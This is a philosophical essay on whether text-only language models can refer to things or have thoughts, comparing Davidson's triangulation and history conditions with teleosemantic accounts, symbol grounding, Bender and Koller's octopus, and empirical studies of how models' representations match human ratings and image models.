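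Names that a model invents are harder to explain by inheritance from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet in favour of the third estate, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take Starlight to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

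The other words in the answer could have inherited their reference from the people who used them. "Committee of Public Safety" has a long history of use, so perhaps "Marion Starlight" refers to whoever fits the description. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name in this way. But the description doesn't fit Robespierre perfectly. The Abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades, wrote the famous pamphlet about the third estate. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died with him. If the name refers to Robespierre despite the error about the pamphlet, something other than the description must connect it to him.

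With a human player, the obvious answer is that she chose Robespierre and then made a mistake about him. To see whether the model had settled on anyone, we could stop it after its description, ask who Marion Starlight is, and repeat this 100 times from the same text. If it answered "Robespierre" 60 times and "Saint-Just" 40 times, there would be little reason to say that the name had referred to Robespierre. If it answered "Robespierre" every time, and went on to answer questions about Starlight's childhood with facts about his, it would be natural to say that it had introduced the name for him. A sceptic could still say that the description had only made "Robespierre" the most probable answer.

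Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could explain the reference instead. They expect that a model could do the task almost as well without training on raters' feedback, in which case the raters' intentions can't be essential. The user might intend the name to refer to whoever the answer describes best, but they think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt. Someone could reject this judgement by comparing the whole exchange to dust that settles in the shape of words. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader's intentions the most promising alternative, but anyone who appeals to readers has to explain why readers can't make dust refer too.

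Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They then appeal to a version of interpretivism on which a system has beliefs and intentions as long as attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On that view, the new name is evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. They include Davidson among the philosophers who hold this view, but he came to require more than a useful explanation, as his example of the heat-seeking missile shows. He would also ask what connects the model with Robespierre, other than text about him.

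Their second task comes closer to meeting Davidson's demand. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. The names and the parts they refer to are both new, so neither can come from the training text. Because the drawing is itself text, the model and its user can both inspect it and correct each other about it. This is the strongest case for saying that a text-only model can name something by Davidson's standards, though it would be naming a few typed characters and not a person or a mouse.

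### What Davidson thinks we can learn from books

Davidson doesn't accept the social externalism that many of these arguments draw on. In "Epistemology Externalized", he gives three reasons for doubting Burge's version of it.

His first reason is that we understand a speaker best by interpreting him as he intended. The man who complains of arthritis in his thigh wants a doctor to look at his thigh. We explain this better by finding out what he thinks the word covers than by giving it the meaning it has for doctors. It is also unclear which group's usage should count. Burge could answer that the man intends to use the word as doctors do, since he accepts their correction. But then the man's own intention makes their usage relevant, which is consistent with Davidson's view.

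The second reason is that people normally know what they think without investigating, but if other people's usage determines the content of the patient's belief, he may not know what he believes. This reason is less convincing, because Burge could apparently give the same answer Davidson gives to this worry in the case of water.

The third is Davidson's general distrust of thought experiments about situations that never arise, such as Burge's imaginary community where doctors use "arthritis" more widely. Burge could reply that people really do defer to experts, and that the imaginary community only illustrates this.

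Davidson still thinks other people are essential to thought. In the introduction to his 2001 collection, he describes triangulation as correcting and adding to versions of both perceptual and social externalism. Other people matter because a speaker responds to things together with them, but they don't have to set a standard for her to follow.

The guanaco example doesn't conflict with this, though it may seem to at first. Someone can have beliefs about guanacos after only reading about them, but Davidson traces the content of those beliefs to her own other concepts. On his account, the writer only tells her how to combine those concepts, so the writer's contact with guanacos doesn't take the place of hers.

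The difference shows if the book is wrong, for example if its only sentence about guanacos describes them as large South American birds. On Kripke's picture, the reader has a false belief about guanacos, just as Luke has one about Peano. Davidson would look at how she intends others to understand her. If she means a kind of large bird, her word isn't about guanacos. If she means whatever animal the book was about, her word is about guanacos, but only because she has her own ideas of books and animals with which to form that intention. So Davidson can accept Kripke's point about borrowed names without accepting that a chain of speakers is enough for thought.

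Davidson's proviso that direct exposure must come in somewhere therefore concerns the thinker's own past. A text-only model can connect "guanaco" with "camel" and "animal", but unlike the reader, it learned those words from text too. If the writers' exposure to camels were enough to satisfy the proviso for the model, it would also be enough for a photocopy of a book about camels, and nobody thinks a photocopy has beliefs.

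Unlike a photocopier, a model can combine what it has read and answer new questions about it. These abilities may make the writers' exposure to camels available to the model in a way that it isn't to a photocopy. But the photocopy has the same kind of link to camels, so an argument that the model thinks about them would have to rest on its abilities. Davidson would still ask how the model acquired those abilities.

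Davidson can still agree with much of what Koch, Green and Grindrod want to establish. In "Turing's Test", he said of a machine and its programmer that the answers have a meaning although the machine means nothing by them. He could say the same of a model and the people who wrote its training text. When the model outputs "Guanacos live in South America", the sentence is about guanacos and is true, whether or not the model believes it.

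## Does training give a model the right kind of history?

A model acquires its abilities in training, so unlike Swampman it has a past that explains why it works as it does. Whether that past could give its internal states content depends on the theory of content. Davidson requires a history of interacting with things in the world, while teleosemantics requires a history of selection, and training looks a good deal like selection.

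### How training selects

Suppose that a network's error varies with one of its weights, *w*, as (*w* − 0.3)² while everything else stays the same. The weight starts at 0.5. The training algorithm calculates the slope of the error at that point, which is 0.4, and moves the weight by a tenth of the slope in the direction that lowers the error, to 0.46. The next step takes it to 0.428, and after enough steps it settles very close to 0.3, where the error is lowest. A real network has billions of weights and no formula this simple, but its weights also have their present values because of how those values, and others near them, affected the error.

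Evolution produces many variants, most of which leave no descendants, whereas the training algorithm keeps adjusting one network. But selected functions need not come from evolution. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that Nicholas Shea counts three processes that can produce them: natural selection, contributing to the persistence of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. On his account, an outcome is a success if earlier outcomes of that kind helped create or strengthen the disposition that now produces it. A rat that presses a lever because pressing used to bring food succeeds when it gets food. By the same standard, a model that outputs "be" after "To be or not to" succeeds if "be" comes next.

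Someone who wants to trace every function back to evolution could still do so for a model. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an algorithm optimised the model, a human optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised the human. Its author sees no need to build this into a theory of meaning, and doing so does seem too permissive, because a similar chain links evolution to everything people make, including spoons.

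In a trained network, only the states that persisted because they helped lower the error have functions. Others are leftovers from the random starting weights, or by-products of changes that lowered the error for other reasons, as the heart's thump is a by-product of its pumping. So far, these functions concern text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that they will always concern text, because developers train a model to predict tokens at every stage, so any beliefs it had would be about correlations between tokens.

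### Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training on text can give a model's states functions that concern the world. On their account, an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. First, it must stand in the right causal-informational relations to that thing, which roughly means that a causal link between them makes the state carry information about it. Second, the state must have the function of carrying that information, because a selection process kept it for doing so. They also apply this to a model's outputs when such states help produce them.

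The first condition is easy to meet, as Coelho Mollo and Millière say. The world affected the training text, including the order of its words, through the people who wrote it. In "Caesar came, saw and conquered", for example, the verbs follow the order of events. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what they have heard and read. Coelho Mollo and Millière put a model in a similar position, one link further along the causal chain. In a blog post about the final version of their paper, they grant that a model depends entirely on such links through other people, and that this is a substantial difference from the biological case.

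The second condition is harder. They accept that the immediate function of a model's states is to help predict the next token. But a thing can perform one function by performing another, as heart muscle pumps blood by contracting. So a state might do something that involves the world by helping to predict tokens.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns post-training. Suppose judges see pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and less falsehood. Asked why a bull charges at a matador's cape, a model gives two answers, that the cape is red and that it is moving. Bulls barely distinguish red and charge because of the movement, so a judge who knows this picks the second answer. The training algorithm then makes answers like the second more probable and answers like the first less so, without letting the model drift too far from its earlier behaviour. After many such pairs,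 the states that survive are those that helped the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on facts about things like bulls and capes. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about such things. The model can still get things wrong, just as a heart can fail to pump blood even though pumping blood is its function. They limit the conclusion to subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy.

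Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as post-training should determine whether a model has content, when pretraining accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content and being impressive are unrelated. This seems right, since a frog's brain has states with content but can't write an essay. But their view has the awkward consequence that a state can gain content without changing. If a pretrained model already uses a state in writing about bulls, and post-training leaves that state as it was because it works well, the state only then comes to be about bulls.

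They argue more cautiously that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways of describing situations than there are situations. Suppose people write about 100 situations and can describe each in 1,000 ways. A network that memorised every description would need 100,000 entries, while one that stored the situations and the ways of wording them separately would need only 1,100. A network has limited room, so training favours the second method, and a network that uses it has some states that correspond to situations.

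Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a view of the board. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that its internal states nevertheless encoded the position on the board, and Nanda and colleagues found that they encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. When Nanda and colleagues changed the activations for one square from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. Its predictions therefore depended on these states, as the argument requires.

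But Othello is an unusually favourable case. The list of moves determines where every piece lies, so the model could work out the position from its text without relying on anyone's eyesight. It would have learned just as much from games a program had generated without a physical board. Written reports about mice don't determine where the mice are, because the writer may have mistaken a sock for a mouse. Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise that games are special and expect pretraining to produce such states only in limited domains.

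### Bulls, or what people think about bulls?

Teleosemantics can also count against text-trained models. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that a pretrained model's features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar view of pretraining, arguing that a model learns patterns in what people say about the world rather than patterns in the world itself.

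Tracking bulls and tracking what people say about bulls lead to different predictions when people are wrong. Many people wrongly think that red makes bulls angry. If most of the training text repeats this, a state that tracks what people say about bulls will lower the prediction error more than a state that tracks bulls. If the judges in post-training believe it too, they will prefer the answer that a bull charges because the cape is red, and training will strengthen whatever produced that answer. So a state may have survived training because it carried information about bulls or because it carried information about what people think about bulls. Both explanations fit the cases where people are right, but only the second fits the cases where they are wrong.

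A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could object that, by the same reasoning, the frog's signal would be about small dark specks, because it occurs for lead pellets as well as flies. Many teleosemanticists avoid this result by looking at what the signal is used for. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau says that a monkey's alarm call is true when the other monkeys' response would help them survive. They look up when they hear the eagle call, which is useful if there is an eagle. Likewise, a frog benefits from flicking out its tongue only if it catches a fly.

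This reply works less well for the model. A frog that swallowed pellets went hungry, so selection worked against its mistakes even if no frog ever noticed them. But when judges share a mistake, their ratings do nothing to correct it. An answer succeeded in training because the judge preferred it, and its truth mattered only as far as it affected her preference. This is close to Davidson's problem of distance, with the judge's opinion as the nearer cause and the bull as the farther one.

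The outcome therefore depends on how developers do the post-training. If judges go by what they already think, the ICML paper's description seems the better one. If they look things up, or test a recipe before they rate it, their ratings can reflect the facts rather than their prior opinions. When a program checks the answers, as happens with much training in mathematics and coding, the result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of a particular answer, although someone has to write the tests and may write bad ones. This sort of training supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion better than their own example of judges does, but the answers are mostly about code and numbers, which a text-only model can encounter anyway.

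The ICML paper adds that a system could be competent in worldly matters, at least in the case of understanding, without its states being directed at the world. If so, the dispute would matter less for what models can do. But states about human beliefs may also have to be about the world. Ana can't think that most people believe bulls hate red unless she can think about bulls. A model whose states were about people's beliefs would seem to need the same ability. If its states concern only which sentences people approve of, then describing them as states about human beliefs overstates what they represent.

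### Cojocariu on borrowed contact

Florin Cojocariu, a master's student at the University of Bucharest, sees an earlier problem in what training selects for. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu 2023) accepts that training is a kind of selection. (The journal issue is dated 2023 but came out in 2026.) Frogs survived by eating the flies they caught, so what a frog's signal is about also drove the selection. A language model deals only with text, and it succeeds when people approve of that text. Raters do apply standards that concern the world, such as accuracy, but the knowledge behind those standards is theirs. A rater compares an answer with what she believes, and a single number goes into the training process. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from the rater's.

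He also objects that a model isn't linked to things in the way the frog is, because "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". The frog's signal stops when the fly goes away. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but nothing in the model responds to a fire.

These are separate complaints, and the first is weaker. An airport dog learns to sniff out explosives because a trainer rewards it. The dog has no use for explosives and doesn't know why anyone wants to find them, so the standard of success is entirely the trainer's. Yet its signal is surely about something in the suitcase, not the trainer's opinions, because the dog smells the suitcase for itself. A standard set by someone else is harmless if the learner has its own contact with things, so Cojocariu's argument depends on the second complaint.

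He illustrates the second with settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars, where gravity is 0.38 of Earth's and going outside without a suit is fatal. The settlers soon use words such as "heavy" and "outside" differently, but the model still suggests that someone who feels tense should step outside for fresh air. This continues until developers train it on the settlers' own writing. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

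The comparison helps his opponents, because a map of Earth is still a map of Earth when it is on Mars. Selection theories predict this. A frog in a laboratory full of pellets keeps flicking its tongue at them, and its signal is still about flies, since flies fed its ancestors. The Mars story shows that the model would give the settlers dangerous advice and that its states don't change with its surroundings, but many human beliefs don't either. Your belief that Caesar crossed the Rubicon will stay the same whatever happens to the river. Cojocariu can make a better argument, which is nearly Davidson's, that you also have states that respond to rivers, while a text-only model has states that respond only to text.

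### What Davidson would add to selection

Marcia Cavell, introducing Davidson's *Problems of Rationality*, sums up what he requires as "a history of engagement with others and with objects in the world". Her summary doesn't mention selection. The man who grew up among cogs means cogs by "dog" because cogs were there when he learned the word, whether or not using it ever benefited him. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state must have been useful in training, but the thing it is about can be however remote. So a text-only model trained on judges' accuracy ratings could fully meet their requirements but not Davidson's history condition.

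Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of enriched uranium doesn't bridge this gap. Davidson would treat uranium as he treats guanacos, since readers understand it through concepts such as metal and poison that rest on things they have met. Coelho Mollo and Millière need to show that a wholly indirect connection to the world is enough, but their human examples all involve connections that are only partly indirect. Full dependence on indirect connections may make no difference in principle, but examples of partial dependence can't show that.

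The two sides also appeal to history to establish different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that models understand language or know anything. Certain neurons in the visual part of the brain represent edges, but nobody supposes that those neurons know what an edge is. Davidson was asking about things that have beliefs. In a passage that Cavell quotes, he allows that a computer may represent information and even strategies, but adds that "the system can't be interpreted as having the information, ends or strategies". He could therefore allow that a trained model's states represent bulls, in that modest sense, and still deny that the model believes anything about them. He couldn't accept that selection by itself turns such representation into belief.

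### A file that nobody trained

If the randomly written file has one billion 16-bit weights, with each bit set by a fair coin toss, the probability that it matches a given trained model is 2 to the power of −16 billion, or about one in 10 to the power of 4.8 billion.

That is the chance of hitting one particular file, but other files would do just as well, because you can usually rearrange the units within a layer, along with their connections, and the network will compute the same thing. With 20 layers of 8,000 units, there are about 10 to the power of 555,000 arrangements. Allowing for all of them lowers the exponent in the original chance by only about one part in 9,000. Nobody will come across a chance duplicate, and we have to judge it as we judge Swampman.

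Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a "Swamp LLM", a language model that appears without any causal history. They hold that its states aren't about anything at first, because they lack such a history and no selection has given them functions. But they think even brief fine-tuning would start to give them functions, much as Davidson thought Swampman simply needed time.

The duplicate has nothing left to learn, and this creates a problem. Suppose developers fine-tune it, the judges approve of all its answers, and the algorithm leaves every weight unchanged. Worse answers would have led to changes, so the weights have now been kept because of their effects, and their states seem to have acquired functions. Yet the file is identical to what it was before the fine-tuning. A selection theorist can accept this, since selection also preserves hearts without improving them. But it is still hard to see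 what the model can now represent that it couldn't represent before.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss a model that is only pretrained but, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights as another model that was both pretrained and post-trained. On their view, the first model has whatever content pretraining can supply, but the states that get their content from post-training in the second model have no content in the first. So two models with identical weights might both have states about Othello boards, while only the post-trained one has states about bulls.

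Engineers try to infer a model's past from its present state. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject biases its activations strongly enough to reveal the subject. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, devised statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, based on their weights. Such tests matter when someone suspects that a company has taken another's model. Both methods would give the wrong answer for a chance duplicate. It would have traces of fine-tuning that never took place, and the tests would show that it was related to the original. This doesn't count against the methods, since theft is always a better explanation than 16 billion lucky coin tosses. But it means that a selected-function theorist can't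 find what the duplicate lacks by examining the file.

### Copies and students

An ordinary copy's weights result from the original's training, although the copy may also look like a Swampman because it comes into being all at once, with abilities it never practised. If developers had trained the original on French text, the copy would now write French, whereas the chance duplicate would have been the same whatever they had done.

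Copying normally preserves functions acquired through selection. Your heart has its function because of what your ancestors' hearts did, and a copied model likewise keeps the functions that training gave the original.

Davidson's position is less clear, because he says that a thinking object must itself have learned a great deal, and a new copy hasn't learned anything. Taken strictly, this would mean that a model would lose its past when moved to another computer. Companies run many copies of a popular chatbot at once, mostly on machines that had no part in training it. It seems more sensible to say that the past belongs to the weights, wherever they are run. For a text-only model, Davidson's verdict is the same either way, because the original never interacted with objects.

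Distillation is a different way of passing on abilities. Developers train a new network, the student, to match the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. Suppose that after "The bull charged at the cape because it was", the teacher gives 0.8 to "red", 0.1 to "moving" and 0.1 to "angry". The student's error is the average of the negative logarithms of its probabilities, weighted by the teacher's. If the student gives the same three probabilities, its error is about 0.64, the lowest possible. If it gives 0.8 to "moving" and 0.1 to each of the others, its error is about 2.09. Distillation would therefore train a student that favors "moving", the better answer, to favor "red" instead.

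The student has a real history of selection, but it was selected for agreement with the teacher. The reasoning about judges who share a mistake suggests that the student's states are about the teacher's outputs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could treat the teacher as one more link in the chain, which becomes more plausible if developers also test the student for accuracy and keep only versions that do well. The same goes for models trained on machine-written text. Developers who use whatever the teacher wrote pass on its errors, but if they keep only proofs that a proof checker accepts and programs that run, the selection again favours correct answers, even though no person wrote them.

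The table sets out the verdicts for text-only models.

| Model | Davidson | Selected-function theorist | Theorist of present dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained original | No thoughts, since it never dealt with things | Has content if training selected states for carrying information about the world | Depends on what it would do |
| Exact copy | Same as the original | Same as the original | Same as the original |
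| Chance duplicate | No thoughts, and nobody's words behind its outputs | No content until further training | Same as the original |
| Distilled, or trained on machine-written text | No thoughts, and a step further from things | Has content, perhaps only about the teacher's outputs | Depends on what it would do, which may differ from the teacher |

The last column doesn't establish that models have content. Fodor relied on what Swampman would say if it came across water, but a text-only model can encounter water only through descriptions. A theorist who relies on such dispositions has to treat the original model and its chance duplicate alike, but could deny content to both. To credit them with content, the theorist would have to count other dispositions, such as those to infer one sentence from another.

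A last case separates Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions. Suppose someone finds the chance duplicate and distils a student from it. The student has a history of selection, because it went through training and its states persisted because they lowered its error. But its information traces back to a machine that was tossing coins. The student can explain why bulls charge, even though its answer has no connection to any bull or to anyone who had ever seen one.

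## How do these conditions differ from the symbol grounding problem?

That student can write a correct paragraph about bulls, and a reader will learn something true from it. Long before there were language models, people asked whether such words could mean anything to the system itself. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own that is not "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

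Suppose you want to learn Chinese and have only a dictionary whose definitions are also in Chinese. You can look up one string of characters after another forever without learning what any of them stands for. Harnad thinks an English speaker would find this task very difficult, but people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar because they already have a language and know a lot about the world. He thinks learning Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language would be impossible, because the learner would have no such background to draw on. In his view, a computer that only manipulates symbols according to their shapes is in much the same position.

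Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules, and neural networks don't count as symbol systems by his definition. But Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the problem for the vectors inside a language model, which also come from text alone.

Harnad's own solution starts with the senses. A system first needs inner copies of the patterns that things cast on its sensors, so that it can compare one horse with another. It also needs detectors, mostly learned, that keep only the features distinguishing horses from whatever it might confuse with them. The word "horse" can then name what one of these detectors picks out. Once some words are grounded this way, the system can learn others from descriptions. If it can pick out horses and stripes, it could learn "zebra" from "a horse with stripes", much as Davidson's reader learns "guanaco" from "camel" and "animal".

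Harnad says that how a detector connects with horses is not a problem, because the connection is purely causal. For Davidson, a purely causal connection raises the problems of distance and width. The light and the pattern on the sensor also cause the detector to respond, and if it has only had to tell horses from mules and donkeys, its record isn't enough to determine whether it detects horses or horses-or-zebras.

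### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) apply Harnad's point to language models. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on the words can't learn this relation.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. He then cuts the cable and answers A himself. A doesn't notice while they are only chatting. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are,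 so he sends something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help, and the octopus can't give any useful advice.

Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can't accept the natural explanation, that these chatbots were trained on far more text than the octopus overheard, because they claim that the amount of text makes no difference. They argue that people keep finding new things to talk about, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This overlooks the possibility that the octopus could work out from descriptions how ropes and coconuts behave. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, makes a similar point about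 language models, which don't have enough room to memorise their training text.

The argument has therefore been a poor prediction of what text-trained systems could do, but the claim about meaning could still be true. An octopus who gave excellent advice about ropes might be unable to pick a rope out of a row of objects, and Bender and Koller take that to show that he doesn't know what "rope" means.

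Defenders of inherited reference reply that his word stands for ropes anyway, because A's and B's words do. Others, including Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill as reported by Millière and Buckner, reply that meaning comes mainly from a concept's place in a network of other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is nothing obvious to point at. This reply works better for "justice" than for "coconut", since we can point at coconuts. Ned Block's version of the theory also required the network to have links with perception and action, which a text-only model lacks.

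However, the octopus differs from a language model because he lives in the sea and can presumably tell a strand of kelp from a shell. This makes him more like the English speaker with the Chinese dictionary. If he overheard enough about how people tie, pull and cut ropes, he might guess that ropes are something like kelp. A text-only model can't make that kind of comparison because it has never perceived any objects.

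Bender and Koller also cite studies of how children learn words. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months didn't learn a label from a speaker behind a screen, but did learn it from someone attending to the same object as they were. The toddlers could see and hear in both cases, so contact with the world wasn't enough, and they also needed a partner who shared their attention. This fits Davidson's account of learning "table" very well, but a finding about how human children learn words doesn't show that thought is impossible without such a partner.

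### Sensors, partners and pasts

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining what connects a system's symbols with things at all. Davidson uses triangulation to answer a further question, which is what the symbols are about, given that they are connected with many things. The history condition requires the connection to come from past interactions with the things the symbols are about. These three requirements are easy to confuse because an ordinary child with a parent meets them all at once.

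Suppose engineers write a robot's program by hand and switch it on for the first time. When they hold a mug up to its camera, it says "mug", and it can tell mugs from bowls and fetch the one they ask for. Harnad thinks we should judge a theory of the mind by abilities like these, so the robot's word is plausibly grounded. But the robot has never encountered a mug before, and Davidson would say of it what he said of the computer that announces dogs, that we have no reason to think it means anything by the word. Harnad does mention "a history of behavioral interactions" with objects, but he is describing how detectors normally develop, and a detector that worked without such a history could sort mugs equally well.

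Arthur, the superdog who works metal alone, has senses and years of experience but has never met another creature. Robin and Friday, the two chance duplicates on the island, have no past. When they first meet, they can both look at a coconut and talk about it, though neither has encountered one before.

A link that works now isn't always necessary either. A sailor who has gone blind can still think about a lighthouse on the other side of the world.

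| Case | Direct link with the things now | Another creature responding to the same things | Past dealings with the things | Davidson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New robot, just switched on | Yes | Not yet | No | No thoughts yet |
| Arthur | Yes | No | Yes | No thoughts |
| Robin and Friday at first meeting | Yes | Yes | No | No thoughts yet |
| Blind sailor and the lighthouse | No | In the past | Yes | Thoughts |
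| Text-only model and mice | No | No | No | No thoughts |

A solution to Harnad's problem would therefore not satisfy Davidson in the first three cases. Other philosophers require less. Burge doesn't think a perceiver needs a partner, and Fodor would look at what the robot is disposed to do rather than at its past. Text-only models are harder for everyone in this debate because, on the subject of mice, they meet none of the requirements directly, so their defenders have to argue that an indirect connection is enough.

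### Where the disputants stand

Søgaard sorts views on language models by the kind of meaning they allow the models to have. He separates inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and things. A system with inferential semantics can tell that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle, while in a system with referential semantics, the word "car" refers to cars.

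Søgaard finds five positions in the literature. Bender and Koller, like the philosopher John Searle before them, hold that language models have neither inferential nor referential semantics. Piantadosi and Hill allow them only the inferential kind. Søgaard himself argued earlier that they have both, because they arrange words much as things are arranged in the world. Koch, Mandelkern and Linzen also allow both, but trace reference to the chain of speakers behind the training text. Patrick Butlin holds that only chatbots have referential semantics, because they have learned from human feedback. Søgaard groups Coelho Mollo and Millière with Butlin, although they have since argued that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough.

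Søgaard defends a sixth position, that both internal structure and outside causes can secure reference. He thinks structure works better for colours and chains of speakers work better for names. One of his arguments against relying on chains of speakers alone uses two models trained on the same text, which contains the sentence "Benny slams the door". Both learn to predict "door", but one links it with "slams" and the other with "Benny". Their words have the same history, yet the first model seems to have understood something that the second missed. This is a good reason to require more than the right history, as Davidson does.

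Søgaard also finds it absurd to say that only chatbots refer. If that were so, feedback that changed none of a model's weights would give it referential semantics that an identical file lacked. But anyone who accepts Davidson's verdict on Swampman already accepts that exact duplicates can differ in this way.

Davidson doesn't fit neatly into any of the five positions. Søgaard counts a system as having semantics if its outputs have content, if its internal states do, or if it understands words. In "Turing's Test", Davidson allowed that the machine's outputs have content, but not that it understands words. Some of the disagreement Søgaard describes may come from treating these three conditions as one. Koch defended a claim about names in a model's output, and Coelho Mollo and Millière defended one about its internal states, so both claims could be true.

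### How much of the world's structure can a model get from text?

Søgaard's appeal to structure depends on evidence that models trained on text arrange words in the same way as the corresponding things are arranged. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how language models arrange colour words with how colours look to people. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked inside language models for the positions of places and the dates of events. Both teams found some of this structure in models trained only on text.

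Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of concepts. They gave four models about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large studies, with the same instructions the human raters had received. Seven of the rating scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct connection with the senses. Six measured how much people experience the thing a word names through a particular sense, such as smell. Five measured how much they experience it by using a particular part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

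People don't agree perfectly with each other, so the researchers used the agreement between pairs of people as their standard. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agree with each other.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Bodily action scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
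| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human standard on any of the eleven scales for senses and actions. GPT-4 did much better, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely related to vision. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways besides image training, and Gemini, which also learned from images, did no better than the text-only models on those eleven scales. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movements than about other things. All four models are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

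A low score doesn't show that a model's word "flower" fails to refer to flowers. A man with no sense of smell might rate people's experience of flowers oddly, but he can still think about flowers.

Other studies compare language models with models trained on images. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on the same representation of the world as they improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. They tested it on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the picture's own caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models produced more matches.

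In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with far more pictures. With 1,024 pictures, an image model and a language model agreed on 13.5% of the neighbours, where chance would give about 1%. With 15 million, they agreed on only 0.8%. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still agreed on 35% or more in the larger collections. Image and language models seem to agree more in a small collection because it offers few close neighbours. If it contains only a handful of cars, both models will match them with each other. Among millions of pictures, the closest neighbour for the image model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while for the language model it is a caption about the same make of car.

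When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed steady as the collection grew. So the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that details missing from the captions don't fully explain the differences. The trend towards closer agreement also levelled off among recent language models when the researchers ranked them by tests of knowledge and reasoning.

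Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, attribute much of the mismatch to next-token prediction. They prove that, under idealized conditions, a text model and an image model will end up with the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, if each is trained separately on pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions or two photographs. The opening of a document and its continuation make a worse pair because they share the writer's habits as well as the subject. On the test with 1,024 pictures, the researchers' text model, with 109 million weights, scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. However, Koepke and colleagues found that this test mainly measures broad categories.

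In Davidson's terms, two captions of one scene are two people's responses to a common cause, and the model learns by treating the captions as alike. It therefore benefits somewhat from the two people's contact with the scene, but it isn't one of the observers and can't answer either of them.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) moved information from one model into another. For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal space that most increases its tendency to output that word. They took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the internal state that a second model had formed from a photograph of a dog. The second model then described the photograph as showing an elephant. They had worked out the rotation from 1,446 words that didn't include "elephant".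 A similar method worked with image classifiers that had never learned from text.

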